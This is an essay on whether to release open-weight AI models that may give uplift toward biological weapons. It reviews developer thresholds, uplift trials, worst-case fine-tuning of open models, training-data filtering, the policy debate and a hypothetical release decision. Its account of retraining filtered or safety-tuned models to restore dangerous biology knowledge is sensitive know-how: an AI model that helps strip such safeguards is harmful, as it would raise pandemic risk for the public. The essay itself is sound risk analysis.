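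In its June 2026 safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it found this hard to say with full confidence. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called that "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, but it could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve the team's chances of success.

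Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again with some uncertainty. It also reached them about Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*System Card*, 2026) and Mythos 5.2 in November.

These judgments rest on less evidence than the definitions suggest. The June trial on catastrophic biological scenarios had five teams of three people, and the one on new chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2 on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have changed the company's mind. The complaint is reasonable, particularly because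 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's policy changes.

### What open-weight developers test

Neither company's threshold directly specifies when weights are safe to publish. OpenAI had to decide that in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019. Because other people could retrain the model, OpenAI tested how capable a retrained copy might be. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and gave it a web browser. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High". It might have slightly increased what people could already do in biology with other open models.

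This is a much better test than asking the finished product dangerous questions and counting refusals. But o3 had outscored most virologists in their own field, so doing worse than o3 doesn't make a model harmless. The comparison with other open models also becomes less reliable over time, because if every developer may release something slightly more capable than the best open model, ten releases could add up to a large increase that nobody approved.

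Other open-weight developers have published less. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. It found that Mistral, the leading French developer, had published only a framework for filtering what users type and no further tests of what its models could do. Both companies may have improved since.

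### A lead of about four months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which limits how much time a company can gain by keeping its weights private. In 2024 it had put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began treating their models as potentially able to help beginners make biological weapons. If the gap between their models and open ones was similar then, open models had reached the same general level by about the end of that year. So much of the benefit of secrecy has probably gone for help with known weapons, but it may remain for help with new ones, since no developer has yet said that a model crosses CB-2.

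Epoch's estimate is about general ability and may not hold for biology. An open model that matches a closed one at programming could be well behind it at virology if the open model's developer left the relevant papers out of the training data.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them. A developer can instead remove that knowledge from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that builds open models), the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each. For some of them, they first filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data.

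The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. The models were tiny by current standards, and one a hundred times larger might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to remove.

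Evo 2 is the main test of excluding dangerous data from sequence models. Its developers left human viruses out of its training data, and its predictions about changes to human viral proteins were close to random. Researchers later retrained it on 110 of these viruses, which restored only a modest part of the lost ability. The retrained model scored about 0.6 on predicting immune escape by COVID variants, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Excluding the data therefore limited people who use the model as released, but it did not prevent a skilled team with computing power from recovering some of the ability, and sequence models are useful mainly to skilled teams.

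Filtering therefore seems better suited to open language models than to open sequence models. It also makes a general chatbot only slightly less useful, since its users seldom ask about virology, while a sequence model trained without viral data is much less useful to vaccine researchers.

### The case for open weights

A strong argument for releasing models openly is that users can keep running them on their own computers even if a government restricts the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it temporarily switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A hospital in Nairobi that had built its records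 system on either model would have lost that system during the shutdown.

Just Security, a national-security law site, points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and many can't afford to depend on a few expensive suppliers. They can instead adapt an open model to their own languages and laws. If American companies stopped releasing weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models, so the United States would lose influence without making the technology scarcer.

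Openness also helps researchers and defenders. Outsiders who have the weights can publish results that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned the government against broad restrictions. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, has a financial interest in the outcome, and so do companies that sell access to closed models.

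Microsoft and Nvidia also say that a system's risk depends on how people use the model and what safeguards surround it, as well as on whether it is open, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). This is true of a bank that installs an open model and adds its own filters, but such safeguards don't reduce the risk from a bioterrorist, who would choose not to use them.

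### The case against irreversible release

The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so any user who wants to start an epidemic can keep them.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an online essay written soon after Opus 4 appeared in 2025, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models could give such help. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like COVID, which, according to the essay, killed around 30 million people.

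Those figures don't quite match. An added chance of 0.1% multiplied by 30 million deaths gives 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.3%, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID. The estimate, which the essay describes as very uncertain, depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

The essay nevertheless concludes that such releases are probably worth the deaths. Its author sees a roughly 30% chance that humans will lose control of much more powerful AI, and thinks open weights help outside researchers prevent this. Someone who thought loss of control very unlikely would reach the opposite conclusion from the same death toll. The author also expects open release to become more clearly harmful once models can speed up the development of new bioweapons, which is close to the capability CB-2 describes.

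One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by releasing only small models and hosting the largest themselves. A hospital or government that wants independence would lose more from this, because it needs a model good enough to do its work.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects the claim that restricting open weights is futile. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach both. He compares the futility claim to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and notes that gun bans work in many countries. This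 comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because police can seize a gun but not every copy of a file. His point about rented computers is better, at least for models too large for individuals to run on their own machines.

### What governments have done

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight AI models, but also too little to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but a year later the leading developers began acting on the possibility that their own models could help novice bioterrorists.

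The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce that risk even if the weights are open. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine one that refuses. A recall could stop companies from offering an open model in Europe, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, so the power is most useful before release, when the Commission may know least about the model.

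American states have mostly required disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, but it doesn't forbid any release. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a federal review of advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials explained the process to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that open-weight models would be exempt. The White House had not published the framework and might never do so. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggests the government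 wanted to keep American companies competitive with China.

The exemption may matter less for biology than it seems, because the review focuses on hacking. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that it covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that submission is voluntary. Open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply. Even a closed model might escape review if it were excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking.

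The policy and the June licence order together are hard to defend as a response to biological risk. The government restricted a hosted model that its developer could monitor and switch off, and reportedly exempted models that nobody can recall after release. MacCarthy would make compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed. This would at least base the rules on what models can do, though it would need a clear legal standard to survive a First Amendment challenge.

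### One hypothetical release

Suppose a company has just finished a general language model that is better at biology than any open model, and wants to publish the weights. All the figures in this section about the model are invented.

The worst plausible outcome is that the model helps someone cause a pandemic that kills millions, so the company should carefully examine even a small probability of this. The possibility alone doesn't settle whether to release the model, since a textbook could in theory contribute to the same disaster.

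To measure uplift, the company recruits 200 biology graduates with laboratory experience who have never worked with viruses, because earlier trials provide little evidence about such people. It gives half of them the new model and half the best existing open model, both without safeguards, and sets them harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a biological weapon. Of the 100 people in each group, 24 succeed with the new model, compared with 12 with the existing one.

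The new model seems to double the success rate, but with groups this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.06 to 3.8. The company should also find out why people failed. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed an analysis of the Massachusetts trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND. According to the analysis, the chatbots' frequent wrong advice suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. If bad advice was still the main obstacle for people using the old model, the next version might help them much more.

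The trial already accounts for existing alternatives because it compares the model with the best open one. If only 6 of 100 graduates had succeeded with just the internet, the company's critics could have called the uplift fourfold, but that would have attributed to this release help that is already available. Future alternatives matter too, because somebody else may release a comparable model in about four months, by Epoch's estimate. If the essay's figure of 100,000 deaths a year applied to this release, a four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives in expectation. The real number should be much smaller, because open models that help amateurs may well exist already.

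One reason to wait is that the company can't take back the weights once it has published them. If it hosts the model now, it can still publish the weights in the spring. By waiting, it would lose some customers and reputation, and the hospital in Nairobi would lose some independence, but the company could make up for most of these losses later.

Vetted access would serve some lawful users better than others. Vaccine laboratories could apply for the version with fewer limits, provided approval takes days and doesn't require the backing of a rich university. Researchers who study the model's inner workings could use the weights on a secure computer, with some inconvenience. Vetted access would work badly for people who want to run the model on private data or without depending on the company. Few of them need advanced virology, so the company could train an open version without that material,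 then retrain a copy to see how much of the danger comes back. If the retrained copy adds little to the danger from existing open models, the company could publish the open version.

On these facts, the company should probably host the full model, vet the users who need its biology, and release the filtered version if it passes that test. It should repeat the comparison every few months. If the graduates had done equally well with both models, and a larger trial confirmed it, biological risk would give the company little reason to withhold the weights. If the model could do the work of a rare weapons expert, even a four-month lead would be worth protecting, because governments could use the time to tighten DNA screening and prepare vaccines.
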